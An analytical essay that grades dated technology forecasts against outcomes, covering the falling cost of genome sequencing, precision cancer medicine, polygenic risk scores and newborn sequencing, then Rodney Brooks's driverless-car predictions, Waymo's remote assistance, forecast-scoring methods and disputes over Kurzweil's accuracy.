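### How far did the price of a genome fall?

By Collins's account, the first human genome cost about $400 million to sequence, and by mid-2010 the price was $9,500. In January 2014 Illumina (2014), whose machines produce most of the world's DNA data, announced a system that could do it for $1,000. The price had fallen about 47% a year since mid-2010, as fast as hard disk drives got cheaper in their best two decades. It had fallen a hundred-thousandfold from $100 million in 2001, though Illumina advertised the drop as thousandfold.

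The $1,000 price applied only to customers who bought ten machines, which cost up to $1 million each. Smaller laboratories paid more. In March 2015, over a year after Illumina's announcement, Collins was still talking about whole genomes for "under $5,000", according to Xconomy's *NIH Director Hails “Stunning Case” as Example of Genomic Revolution* (2015). He had forecast in Nature that the price would fall below $1,000, slightly stricter than the version in the table. He was a few years early on that wording for an ordinary laboratory.

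After 2014 the price of sequencing a genome fell more slowly. In MIT Technology Review's *EmTech* (2014), Illumina's president, Francis de Souza, doubted that another tenfold drop was possible. In 2017 he announced that Illumina was aiming for $100. Two years later, ASCP's *Illumina Technology Could One Day Bring Cost Of Decoding Entire Human Genome* (2019) still put the price at about $1,000, and GEN (2019) reported that the company was still working toward its target. In 2022 Illumina launched a machine that could sequence a genome for $200, and a start-up called Ultima Genomics promised to do it for $100. The drop from $1,000 to $200 took under nine years, an average fall of about 17% a year.

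De Souza also forecast in 2014 that the world would have sequenced 1.6 million human genomes by 2017, up from 228,000. Only Illumina could count them, so outsiders can't check the forecast. His remark in the same interview that "the bottleneck now is not the cost" has held up better.

### How many cancer patients does it help?

Cancer should be the easiest case for personalized medicine, because mutations drive tumours and a drug that blocks the product of one mutation can work very well in patients who have it. Collins described Beverly Sotir, a non-smoker whose advanced lung cancer kept growing through chemotherapy. A test found a genetic change called an ALK fusion in her tumour, and some of her tumours disappeared on the drug crizotinib. Three quarters of patients with the fusion responded to the drug, but Collins also said that only about 5% of lung cancer patients have the fusion.

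His 2014 forecast was about testing, and testing has spread slowly. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for broad sequencing of tumours in 2018. Kang and her colleagues at Georgetown examined the claims of nearly 400,000 Medicare patients with one of five common cancers and found that the share who had any genomic test rose from 6% in 2016 to 16.7% in 2023 (Georgetown University, *Despite Medicare Coverage, Many Cancer Patients Still Do Not Receive Testing*, 2026).

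Genomic testing is more common among patients whose cancer has spread, since they have the most to gain. In a review of 26,000 such patients, 35% had broad genomic profiling, and the share rose from 32% to 39% during the study, according to ASCP's *Only A Third Of Patients With Advanced Cancer Had Molecular Testing* (2025). A larger study, *Trends and Disparities in the Use of Next-Generation Sequencing*, used records from 280 American cancer clinics. Most patients with the most common advanced cancers had no sequencing, and lung cancer patients in the poorest fifth waited 1.6 times as long for it as those in the richest fifth, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Most patients with advanced cancer still not receiving genomic testing, study finds* (2026).

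Even these figures overstate how much of the forecast has arrived. Collins spoke of a "complete DNA characterization" of each cancer, but two leading tests that American regulators approved in 2017 read only 468 and 324 of the about 20,000 human genes.

Testing is only useful if there is a drug to match the result. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist and persistent critic of weak evidence in his field, estimated with colleagues how many American cancer patients have such a match. *Estimation of the Percentage of US Patients With Cancer Who Benefit* (Marquart, Chen and Prasad, 2018) gave the first estimate, and *Updated estimates of eligibility for and response to genome-targeted oncology drugs* (Haslam, Kim and Prasad, 2021) extended it to 2020.

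Nobody counts patients with advanced cancer nationally, so both papers use deaths as a stand-in. For each type of cancer $i$, let $D_i$ be the number of deaths in a year, $m_i$ the share of tumours with the mutation and $r_i$ the share of treated patients whose tumours shrink. Then

$$\text{eligible} = \frac{\sum_i D_i m_i}{\sum_i D_i}, \qquad \text{responding} = \frac{\sum_i D_i m_i r_i}{\sum_i D_i}$$

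where the sum in the denominator covers all cancer deaths. Marquart and colleagues work through the example of afatinib, a lung cancer drug approved in 2013. Lung cancer killed 159,480 Americans that year. About 85% had the right type of lung cancer, and 15% of those had the right mutation, which makes 20,334 people, or 3.5% of all cancer deaths. Half of them (50.4%) could expect their tumours to shrink, so the drug could help about 1.8% of all patients.

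| Share of US patients with advanced cancer | 2006 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for a genome-targeted drug, first estimate | 5.09% | 8.33% | |
| Eligible, updated estimate | 5.13% | 8.82% | 13.60% |
| Responding, first estimate | 0.70% | 4.90% | |
| Responding, updated estimate | 2.73% | 5.48% | 7.04% |

The two estimates of how many patients responded in 2006 differ by a factor of four, probably because of an early lung cancer drug that doctors then gave to patients with or without the relevant mutation. The later paper seems to use the drug's high response rate among patients with the mutation, and the earlier paper its low rate across all patients. The growth in responses since 2006 is therefore uncertain, but the 2020 level is less so.

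A response means that the tumour shrank by at least 30%, not that the patient was cured. The median response lasted 17.6 months. The drug makers' trials often had no comparison group, and many of the drugs have not been shown to extend patients' lives.

The 7% is close to an upper limit, because Haslam and colleagues assumed that every patient was tested and every eligible patient got the best drug. If only 35% were tested, and those patients were typical, the figure would fall to about 2.5%. The true figure is probably between the two, since doctors first test the cancers where a match is most likely, and older single-gene tests also find some mutations. The method is too strict in other ways, because it leaves out patients who take a drug for an unapproved use and undercounts diseases such as chronic myeloid leukaemia, in which a targeted drug works so well that few patients die.

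Proponents report a much higher figure. Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, checked 47,000 sequenced tumours against their own lists of useful mutations from 2017 and 2022. The share with at least one marker for a standard treatment rose from 8.9% with the 2017 list to 31.6% with the 2022 list, according to their paper *What proportion of cancer patients may benefit from precision oncology*. Both checks used the same tumours, so the whole rise came from new drugs and new knowledge.

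The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the figures measure different things. Haslam and colleagues also counted "genome-informed" treatment, meaning any drug that doctors choose after a genomic test, even if it doesn't attack the mutation itself. On that definition, 27.3% of patients were eligible in 2020 and 11.1% responded. The New York figure covers only eligibility, among patients at a specialist hospital. In the English 100,000 Genomes Project, 16% of about 10,500 cancer patients were eligible for an approved drug.

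About 40% of patients who get a broad test have a mutation that a drug might target, but only 10–15% receive a matching drug, according to *Personalized immunotherapy in cancer precision medicine*. Some patients with such a mutation become too ill for treatment, and others can't get the drug or a place in a trial. Marquart and colleagues describe a French trial, MOSCATO-1, that enrolled 1,035 patients. Of these, 199 received a matched drug and 22 (2.1% of those enrolled) had tumours that shrank.

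The decade's bigger advance, checkpoint inhibitors, relied much less on genetics. These drugs release a brake on the patient's immune system, and doctors can give most of them without sequencing the tumour. Using a similar method, Haslam and Prasad (2019) calculated in *Estimation of the Percentage of US Patients With Cancer Who Are Eligible* that 43.63% of American cancer patients were eligible for a checkpoint inhibitor in 2018 and 12.46% could expect a response. The response figure is more than twice that for genome-targeted drugs in the same year.

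### Why didn't cheap sequencing make common diseases predictable?

For a few diseases, one faulty gene largely determines who gets ill, but heart disease, diabetes and most other common illnesses depend on thousands of variants that each have a very small effect. If one of these variants raises a person's lifetime risk of heart disease from 20% to 22%, a doctor who learns this will give the same advice as before, however cheap the test was.

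Collins knew in 2010 that the genetic variants found so far explained only a small part of heritability. He expected whole-genome sequencing to find the rest, including rare variants with larger effects, and thought predictions would improve within five years. By 2025 geneticists had recovered most of the missing heritability from the whole genomes of nearly 350,000 people in the UK Biobank, a British research collection. But most of it was in common variants with tiny effects, with a much smaller part in rare variants. The forecast was partly met, since the missing heritability was found, but late and in a less useful form.

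Researchers can add the small effects together in a polygenic risk score:

$$S = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) a person has of variant $i$, and $\beta_i$ is the size of its effect. The best argument for these scores came in 2018, when Amit Khera and colleagues found that 8% of people, most of them unaware of it, had at least three times the usual risk of coronary disease by this measure.

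However, doctors can already predict heart disease quite well from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, so a polygenic score helps only if it improves on that prediction. Joshua Elliott and colleagues tested this in 2020 on about 350,000 people in the UK Biobank. They measured how often each method gave a higher risk to someone who later developed heart disease than to someone who did not. The result was 0.61 for the polygenic score alone, 0.76 for the ordinary risk factors and 0.78 for both together, where guessing would give 0.5.

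A gain of 0.02 in predictive accuracy may still be useful, because a genetic score needs measuring only once and is available decades before a person's blood pressure rises. Some breast cancer clinics combine a score with family history to decide who should have earlier scans. But few family doctors use the scores, which are less accurate for people without European ancestry because most of the research data come from Europeans.

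In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered 23andMe, the best-known company selling genetic predictions, to stop selling unapproved health reports. The FDA later allowed a limited set. The company gathered about 15 million customers, but it was hurt by the fact that most of them bought one test and had little reason to come back. A data breach in 2023 also hurt it. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, four years after investors had valued it at about $6 billion, and a non-profit led by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought it for $305 million.

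### Sequencing every newborn

In 2009 Jay Flatley, then Illumina's chief executive, predicted that reading every baby's genome at birth would be routine by 2019, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. He expected only social and legal obstacles. The forecast was clearly wrong, though he made it a few months before the period graded here. At a conference a few years later he invited his audience to "imagine every baby sequenced at birth", Clinical Omics reported, but gave no date. Collins expected it within "the next few decades", according to Clinical Laboratory News, and that period has not ended. In Illumina's *Leadership perspectives*, the company's chief medical officer still describes it as "on the horizon".

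Some healthy babies clearly benefit from genetic sequencing. leapsmag's *Genetically Sequencing Healthy Babies Yielded Surprising Results* (2019) describes Cora, who had 40% of the normal level of the enzyme biotinidase. That was enough to pass the standard heel-prick test but possibly too little for normal brain development. Doctors found the deficiency because she was in a sequencing experiment, and a cheap vitamin supplement treats it.

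When a whole population is screened for rare diseases, most alarms can be false even if the test is accurate. Suppose a disease affects one baby in 50,000, and a test never misses it but gives a false alarm for one healthy baby in 5,000. Among 100,000 newborns, the test would find both sick babies and wrongly flag 20 others, so ten of every eleven alarms would be false. Testing for 200 such diseases would flag about 4,400 babies, 4,000 of them healthy. Each would need follow-up tests, and some parents would worry for years, because doctors can find a variant without knowing whether or when it will cause illness.

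Large studies are now testing genome sequencing of newborns. Genomics England's Generation Study began in 2024 and aims to sequence 100,000 newborns and look for more than 200 treatable conditions. In June 2025, before the study had finished, the British government announced that it wanted every baby in England to have the test within ten years. In New York, the GUARDIAN study reported in 2024 that it had identified a serious condition in 120 of its first 4,000 babies, only 10 of whom standard screening had caught. Most of the 120 had an enzyme deficiency that is usually harmless unless the child is exposed to certain drugs, foods or infections.

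In 2025 NIH funded a study of up to 30,000 newborns in as many as ten states, and Florida set up its own pilot. But that year the US health department also disbanded the expert committee that advised on which diseases the states should screen for.

### Why do small groups of patients make treatment slow?

Personalized medicine divides patients into smaller and smaller groups, which makes each drug more precise and each trial harder to run. If a trial needs $n$ patients with a mutation that a share $q$ of patients have, its organisers must test about

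$$\frac{n}{q}$$

people. A trial of 200 lung cancer patients with Beverly Sotir's ALK fusion means testing 4,000. For a mutation that one patient in 200 has, it means testing 40,000. Cheaper sequencing lowers the cost of each test but doesn't create more patients.

Drug companies must also recover their costs from fewer buyers. If a drug costs a round $1 billion to develop, the company must recover $10,000 from each of 100,000 patients, or $500,000 from each of 2,000. This is one reason so many cancer drugs reach so few people. Nearly half of the cancer drugs that American regulators have approved since 1998 are precision therapies, according to *Nearly half of oncology drugs approved since 1998 are precision therapies* (Medical Xpress, 2023), yet in 2020 only about one patient in seven was eligible for a genome-targeted one.

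In the extreme case, a treatment is made for a single patient. KJ Muldoon was born in Pennsylvania in August 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood and kills about half the babies who have its severe form. In about six months, Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and their colleagues designed a gene editor to correct a single wrong letter in his DNA and tested it in mice and monkeys. He received the first of three doses in February 2025. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, and he went home in June.

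None of the ten forecasts anticipated KJ's treatment. Collins came closest in 2010, when he wrote that treatments based on a detailed understanding of disease might be the most profound result of genomics in the long run, and he sensibly gave no date. KJ's treatment would fulfil a forecast that such a treatment will be given at least once, but a forecast that a certain share of patients will receive one is much further from being met. The next child with CPS1 deficiency will probably have a different mutation and need a different editor.

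The FDA has tried to shorten that process. In November 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Prasad, who by then ran its centre for vaccines and gene therapies, described a "plausible mechanism" pathway. A company that has successfully treated several patients in a row with custom-made therapies could get approval for the method without a conventional trial, if the cause of the disease is known and tests confirm that the treatment hit its target. The company would then have to keep collecting evidence. Prasad had spent years criticising approvals that relied on small trials without a comparison group, and the new pathway relies on even smaller ones. But when a fatal disease is well understood, doctors know what happens to untreated babies, which gives a fairly clear comparison, whereas a shrinking tumour does not show that a patient will live longer.

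Regulators have had less success with ordinary genetic tests. In 2014 Illumina's chief medical officer, Rick Klausner, wanted the government to regulate cancer tests because doctors were often choosing drugs on slim evidence. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to regulate tests made by individual laboratories, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

### Did the genome project break its promises?

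Michael Joyner, a physiologist at the Mayo Clinic, and Nigel Paneth, an epidemiologist at Michigan State University, argued in 2019 that the predictions for precision medicine had not come true. Their article *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* begins with Francis Collins's 1999 description of how doctors would use the genome to predict, prevent and treat disease in 2010. It also quotes his forecast from 2000 of "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in another 15 or 20 years. In *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, they say the underlying mistake was believing that DNA variation would prove to be closely linked to the diseases that kill most people.

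Collins had already judged his own predictions more favorably. In 2010 he reprinted six from a slide he had shown in 2000 and concluded that all had come true, with caveats, though he wrote in the same article that the genome project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Both can be true, because most of the six predictions were about whether tests and treatments would be available or what laws would be in place, while Joyner and Paneth were asking whether people were healthier.

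Collins also told Big Think that nobody who understood the path from discovery to treatment could have expected medicine to change completely within a year or two, and that he hoped he had never said so. He hadn't, but his critics were judging him on his 10- and 20-year forecasts. When asked again in 2018 to answer people who thought the project had failed, he began with cancer, saying that a patient diagnosed that day would want the tumour sequenced (NIH, 2018). This was good advice, but Managed Healthcare Executive reported eight years later that most American patients with the common advanced cancers still weren't getting their tumours sequenced.

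The evidence since 2019 supports Joyner and Paneth on common diseases. Polygenic scores have improved, but no large trial has shown that using them prevents heart attacks or deaths. Joyner and Paneth look too pessimistic about diseases with a single genetic cause. Collins's laboratory helped find the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, and thirty years later, in the year of the critique, American regulators approved a drug combination that corrects the faulty protein in about 90% of patients. At that pace, a gene identified in 2014, when Collins spoke to USA Today, would lead to a treatment in 2044.

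## Did the sceptics forecast better than the enthusiasts?

Joyner and Paneth criticised the genome forecasts after most of the results were in. Very few sceptics put dates on their doubts beforehand. Rodney Brooks did so most thoroughly, in a list he published on 1 January 2018. He had run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes, so he had nothing against the machines, but he thought people were expecting them too soon. His dates have held up much better than the carmakers', though he made one large error, which he doesn't accept was an error.

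### What did Brooks predict, and why?

Brooks used three labels to date his predictions. "NET 2022" means no earlier than 2022, "BY 2031" means no later than 2031, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050, when he will be 95. Some items have two labels. For example, he expected a major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and no later than 2031.

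Brooks chose the dates for his predictions partly by asking how much of a technology was already in use at scale. Electric cars looked easy because carmakers had a century of practice with most of the parts. The hyperloop, which would send passengers through sealed tubes at very high speed, looked hopeless because nobody had demonstrated anything close to it. Driverless cars fell in between. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres along a public motorway, yet thirty years later Waymo had only just begun running cars with nobody at the wheel around Phoenix. Brooks thought engineers had spent those decades working on the driving and had done very little on the rest of a taxi driver's job, such as picking people up and dropping them off.

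Brooks also argued that even finished technologies spread slowly. Engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet, IPv6, in 1996. There were no technical obstacles to adopting it, but in 2014 about 99% of traffic still used the old system. Brooks admitted that his own method would have predicted that everyone would be using IPv6 by about 2010.

He described the first services well, expecting taxis that would stay within parts of certain cities, perhaps only at certain hours and in good weather. But he also expected cities to set aside lanes and districts for them, whereas Waymo's cars share ordinary streets with other traffic.

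### How did his driverless-car forecasts turn out?

The table shows grades for his eleven predictions about where and how driverless cars would operate. A "no earlier than" prediction counts as met if the event did not happen before the stated year.

| Claim | Date | Grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | NET 2021 | Met | Nobody built one |
| Such a lane where cars communicate and drive faster and closer together | NET 2024 | Met | Nobody built one |
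| Taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | NET 2022 | Met | Cruise began charging for rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
| Parcel delivery in a small part of a major US city | NET 2023 | Met, arguably | Nuro, a start-up, began a pizza delivery trial in part of Houston in 2021 |
| Profitable garage where cars park themselves | NET 2023 | Met | German regulators approved a self-parking system at Stuttgart airport in late 2022, but it was not a proven business |
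| Taxi services in 10 major US cities, with cars that people drive at other times | NET 2025 | Met | Waymo had 11 cities by April 2026, without the shared use |
| Taxi service in a major US city with free choice of pick-up point | NET 2032 | Missed | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 |
| Taxi services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Not yet due | Waymo had about 14 |
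| Major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | Not yet due | No city has done it |
| Taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | Not yet due | |
| Such bans cover most of the downtown in most US cities | NET 2045 | Not yet due | |

Six of the seven Brooks predictions that can be settled were correct. Three of the six were about special lanes and garages that hardly anyone tried to build. Brooks (2022) asked in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* whether he deserved credit for these three. He had thought such lanes and garages were the quickest route to some kind of automation, and had assumed that others would agree. He marked the first lane prediction as too optimistic, although it was correct as written.

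His dates for the first taxi service and for ten cities are more impressive, because something close to each event followed soon afterwards. Cruise started charging five months after the first date, and Waymo passed ten cities about fifteen months after the second. Treating the dates as point forecasts gives delay ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, against 1.6 for Brin, who did best among the enthusiasts who promised a public driverless service. This flatters Brooks a little, since he presumably expected both events some time after the earliest possible date. He also lost faith in the first one at the wrong moment. On 1 January 2022 he wrote that it would prove "wildly optimistic", and Cruise was charging passengers by June. (His scorecards since then give the date as 2021, though the original post had 2022. The grade is the same either way.)

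Electric cars, the technology Brooks had classed as easy, were his clearest case of excessive optimism. He said they would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and some readers called him a pessimist. The share was 1.7% in 2020. It briefly reached 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, as buyers hurried to use an expiring tax credit, but was below 8.5% over the first nine months of that year. The forecast will be correct because the share won't reach 30% before 2027, but Brooks calls it "probably wildly optimistic". In early 2025 he estimated that the share was doubling every four to five years. At that pace it would rise from 8.5% to 30% in seven to nine years, or around 2033, which would give his date a delay ratio of about 1.7.

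### Does a car with remote help count as driverless?

The missed item is a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations", even if it covers only part of a city. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he didn't count it, because remote staff can advise the cars. That month he introduced a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what he had ruled out but depend on people behind the scenes.

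In a Hacker News discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern called Brooks's complaints about Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty". Gwern thought that a few odd incidents over millions of miles proved nothing, and that only the best self-driving car matters to whether self-driving cars exist. A year later, in calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, the commenter bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and cited as evidence Waymo's roughly 10,000 miles per "disengagement" in California. Another commenter replied that a disengagement means the car has gone back to manual control, so remote advice doesn't count as one. The figure therefore doesn't rebut Brooks's criticism.

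Brooks's own wording in 2018 is better evidence against him. He did not mention remote help in that post, and he contrasted Waymo's "actual unoccupied cars" with a joke about a driverless Uber that had two people in the front seats, so "driverless" there meant that nobody was in the car. A year later he added that nobody could be "operating it remotely" either, a condition he repeated in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020). But advising a car is different from operating it, as he acknowledged in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (Brooks, 2025), where he wrote that remote staff do not control the steering, brakes or accelerator. In January 2026 he said that level 4 had been implicit all along, and level 4 allows remote advice.

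Brooks had a stronger case in the early years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), he refused to count Waymo's service in the Phoenix suburbs because the company would not say that each remote overseer looked after more than one car. With one overseer per car, Waymo would only have moved the driver's job to an office.

A commenter named tsimionescu proposed a test of this in the discussion that sashank_1509 (2025) began. If the cars need help every mile or two, with an operator for every one or two cars, they are not really self-driving. If they need help every 20 to 100 miles, and one operator covers dozens of cars, Waymo has succeeded and Brooks was wrong. Nobody in the thread knew which was true. Waymo now has one remote worker on duty for every 43 cars. At its reported mileage, a request every two miles would mean that each worker answered one every 21 seconds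 around the clock. The frequency Brooks quoted in 2025, every one to two miles, is therefore hard to believe.

Two other defences do have a basis in the 2018 post. Brooks wrote that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations, and Waymo has not shown that it makes a profit. He also complains that Waymo sometimes drops him half a block from his house and, unlike an Uber driver, gives him no way to change this. The drop-off complaint is minor, since his alternative in 2018 was a service with marked stops like a bus route. The profit condition is more serious, and a grader who applied it strictly would leave the item open until 2032. But Waymo's half a million paid rides a week go far beyond a demonstration.

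Brooks has also undermined his own position by agreeing to count Waymo-style services towards his fifty cities, because a Waymo that counts as a driverless taxi for that total must also count as one in San Francisco.

### Did sceptics underestimate the growth after 2023?

California's suspension of Cruise in October 2023 proved sceptics right about that company, but not about Waymo. Some sceptics thought the suspension had settled the argument, and the *Los Angeles Times* column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) declared them "ultimately validated" by the authorities' decision to order robotaxis off the streets. Waymo was still operating, however, and within six months of the column it had opened to everyone in San Francisco.

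Brooks was more careful, but he also expected too little. In January 2026, Waymo was in five cities and had promised five more that year. Brooks noted that it would then have to quintuple in 2027 to beat his forecast about fifty cities, which he thought unlikely. By September it was in about 14, so in December it needed to grow about three and a half times. If it grew at the same rate in 2027 as in 2026, it would end the year in about 39. The target is also slightly easier to reach than his arithmetic implies, because his forecast was about the hundred biggest cities, and the Phoenix area contains several of them. Fifty by the end of 2027 still looks unlikely, especially after California's freeway ban, but it is no longer out of the question.

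His judgement of Tesla has already proved wrong. He wrote that month that the Cybercab, Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment", and that he would not be surprised if it never arrived. Eleven months later it was running in Austin and Dallas, though only in small numbers.

### How did other dated doubts hold up?

Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found a research programme on automated transport at the University of California, Berkeley, published his forecasts in Scientific American in June 2016, in *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*. He started from the safety of human drivers in the United States, who in 2011 had a fatal crash about once in 3.3 million hours of driving and an injury crash about once in 64,000 hours. He argued that software would have to be at least as safe, and that engineers had no practical way to prove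 that such complicated code was safe.

He concluded that level 5 cars, which can drive everywhere, would not arrive much before 2075, so it is too early to test his forecast. He had earlier said "after 2040", but people started quoting him as saying "in 2040", which turned a lower limit into a predicted date.

Shladover was more hopeful about level 4. Within about ten years, he expected garages where cars park themselves, slow shuttles on campuses, and trucks and buses in their own lanes. He thought the most widespread use would be private cars that drove themselves on mapped freeways in fair weather. Shuttles and a self-parking garage in Stuttgart have arrived, but nobody sells a private car with level 4 freeway driving.

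Shladover did not foresee driverless taxis on ordinary city streets, and joked that in places where pedestrians run into the road, people should walk or take the subway. Waymo instead carried passengers through cities for years before taking them onto freeways, where it then ran into trouble. Freeways have fewer surprises, but a car that is unsure can usually stop safely at low speed and can't at high speed. Shladover also worried that cars with machine learning would each learn from their own trips until identical models behaved differently. Companies avoided this by training the software centrally and sending the same version to the whole fleet.

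The most precise sceptical forecast came in 2019, after the period graded here. In April, Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, promised to eat every one on the road at the end of 2020. There were none. Their forecast of exactly zero, for a date only twenty months away, could easily have been wrong.

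### How can "not before" and "by" be compared?

Most sceptical forecasts carry less risk of being wrong than that. A "no earlier than" forecast holds even if the event happens long after the stated year. As a commenter called rexreed pointed out, "no earlier than 2025" would still be true of flying cars if they became common in 2060. Brooks expects to mark his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, as "not wrong", although he now thinks they were far too hopeful. Warnings without a year carry even less risk. Fortune (2015) reported that many engineers expected a completely autonomous car to take "decades", which nobody can check yet.

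Another commenter, Denzel, defended Brooks by pointing out that Brooks was answering executives who had promised much earlier dates. "No earlier than 2022" was a substantial claim when General Motors was promising driverless taxis in dense cities for 2019. Such a claim is riskier the later its date, and of Brooks's settled predictions, the one that failed had the latest date.

A fairer comparison would ask both sides for the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year. If $F_t$ is that probability for year $t$, and $o_t$ is 1 if the event had happened by then and 0 if not, the average squared gap over $n$ years is

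$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(F_t-o_t)^2$$

This is the Brier score applied to each year in turn, and lower is again better. Neither side gave probabilities for each year, but the formula still works if we treat their predicted dates as certain.

For the first limited taxi service in a major city, which arrived in 2022, Brooks scores a perfect 0 over 2018 to 2021. General Motors scores 0.75 because it was wrong at the end of three of those four years. For the service with free choice of pick-up point, which arrived in 2024, Brooks scores 0.57 because he was wrong at the end of eight of the fourteen years from 2018 to 2031. Someone certain it would arrive in 2021, the year Ford and Lyft had named for their own plans, would have been wrong for three years and scored 0.21. A forecaster who raised the probability in equal steps from 1/14 in 2018 to 1 in 2031 would have beaten them both with a score of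 0.08.

Brooks forecast the first limited service better and the flexible one worse. His 2032 date for the flexible service allowed about 2.2 times as long as it took (a ratio of actual to forecast time of 0.46). General Motors was too early by the same factor.

Brooks predicted the spread of driverless cars much more accurately than Foxx. Foxx expected them across the country by 2021, while Brooks said they would be in ten cities no earlier than 2025. Waymo reached ten cities in early 2026. Most of the World Economic Forum's respondents were off by a factor of thousands.

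In March 2022 John Carmack, a programmer then advising the virtual-reality company Oculus, bet Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, $10,000 for the winner's chosen charity. Carmack wins if level 5 cars are "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by 1 January 2030, according to Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*. As of December 2026 nobody offers such a car, so Atwood is ahead.

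The two men could still argue over the terms, because a taxi service that worked only in major cities would not count as level 5, even if it had reached fifty of them. The equal stakes suggest only that Carmack thought the chance was above 50% and Atwood thought it was below. Atwood could have made the same bet if he had put the chance at 45% or at 1%.

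## Why do people who grade futurists reach opposite verdicts?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became a director of engineering at Google, has published hundreds of dated predictions about technology. Graders have put his success rate at 7%, 30%, 42% and 86%, the last being his own figure. Some of that spread comes from disputes about what existed in a given year, but most of it comes from different rules for interpreting, counting and crediting predictions. The choice of rules can change the results for the forecasts of the 2010s just as much.

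### Luu's strict marking

The 7% comes from Dan Luu, who in 2022 wanted to know which ways of predicting the future work. He graded predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of futurists, counting a prediction as correct only if every part of it was true by its date. He left out predictions that something "may" happen. For comparison, he added people he remembered as having been right.

| Forecaster | What Luu graded | Correct |
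|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list of his predictions for 1985 to 2019 | 4 of 59 (7%) |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | The opening chapters of *Futurewise* (1998) | 8 of 79 (10%) |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Nine predictions from a 2004 essay | 4.5 of 9 (50%) |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Caplan's own record of public bets | 23 of 23 (100%) |

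Several futurists on the list, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, made predictions too vague to score. The contrast group also included Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders of the 1990s, whose internal memos became public in a court case. The memos gave no deadlines, so Luu judged only their general picture of the future, which he thought was uncannily accurate.

Luu blames the futurists' results on shared habits, starting with shallow knowledge of the subject. Dixon correctly predicted that people would back up their files online, but he reasoned that copying a hard disk would take a thousand floppy disks, when disks holding fifty times as much as a floppy were already common. Others applied one big idea to everything. Kaku expected optical fibre to survive and microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020, largely because he thought of fibre as a "quantum" technology and microprocessors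 as something older.

Kurzweil was too confident in exponential curves. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year annually. The actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it was shrinking.

The last habit was failing to review past errors. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, a pessimist Luu discusses alongside the optimists, opened a 1968 book by predicting mass famine in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Yegge, by contrast, thought readers of Luu's earlier review had graded him too generously.

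These explanations are plausible, but a contrast group chosen from memory is weak evidence for them, even though Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. The tasks also differed. Yegge mostly predicted five to ten years ahead. Caplan takes the safe side of bets that other people should not have offered. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month.

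Luu also mentions Steve Ballmer, Gates's successor at Microsoft, who had equally good information and still said the iPhone had "no chance" of a significant market share. A contrast group that included Ballmer would have made deep knowledge look less useful.

### How did Kurzweil get 86%?

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*: 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" mostly meant a few years late, which he thought fair because the book made its predictions by decade.

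Outsiders rated the same book lower. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their marks, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, recruited through a volunteering website called Youtopia, gave 30% and 57%. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing his own predictions.

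Counting late predictions as correct explains little of the difference. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, Kurzweil's score for himself falls only to 78%, which is 36 points above what Armstrong's volunteers gave him. Most of the remaining gap comes from how he interpreted his own predictions. He had predicted that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted phones in shirt pockets and music players clipped to sleeves as examples. He had also predicted more than a hundred computers in the average household. He marked this "essentially correct", although the estimates he cited came to about 30 in a home and 30 or more in a car.

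Kurzweil also counted a prediction as correct if the product existed at all. When a critic said that displays projecting images onto the eye had not arrived, he pointed to units used by the US Army and a Japanese company's glasses. Luu, grading a similar prediction about displays in eyeglasses, argued that a few specialised uses could not count as a success because pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999.

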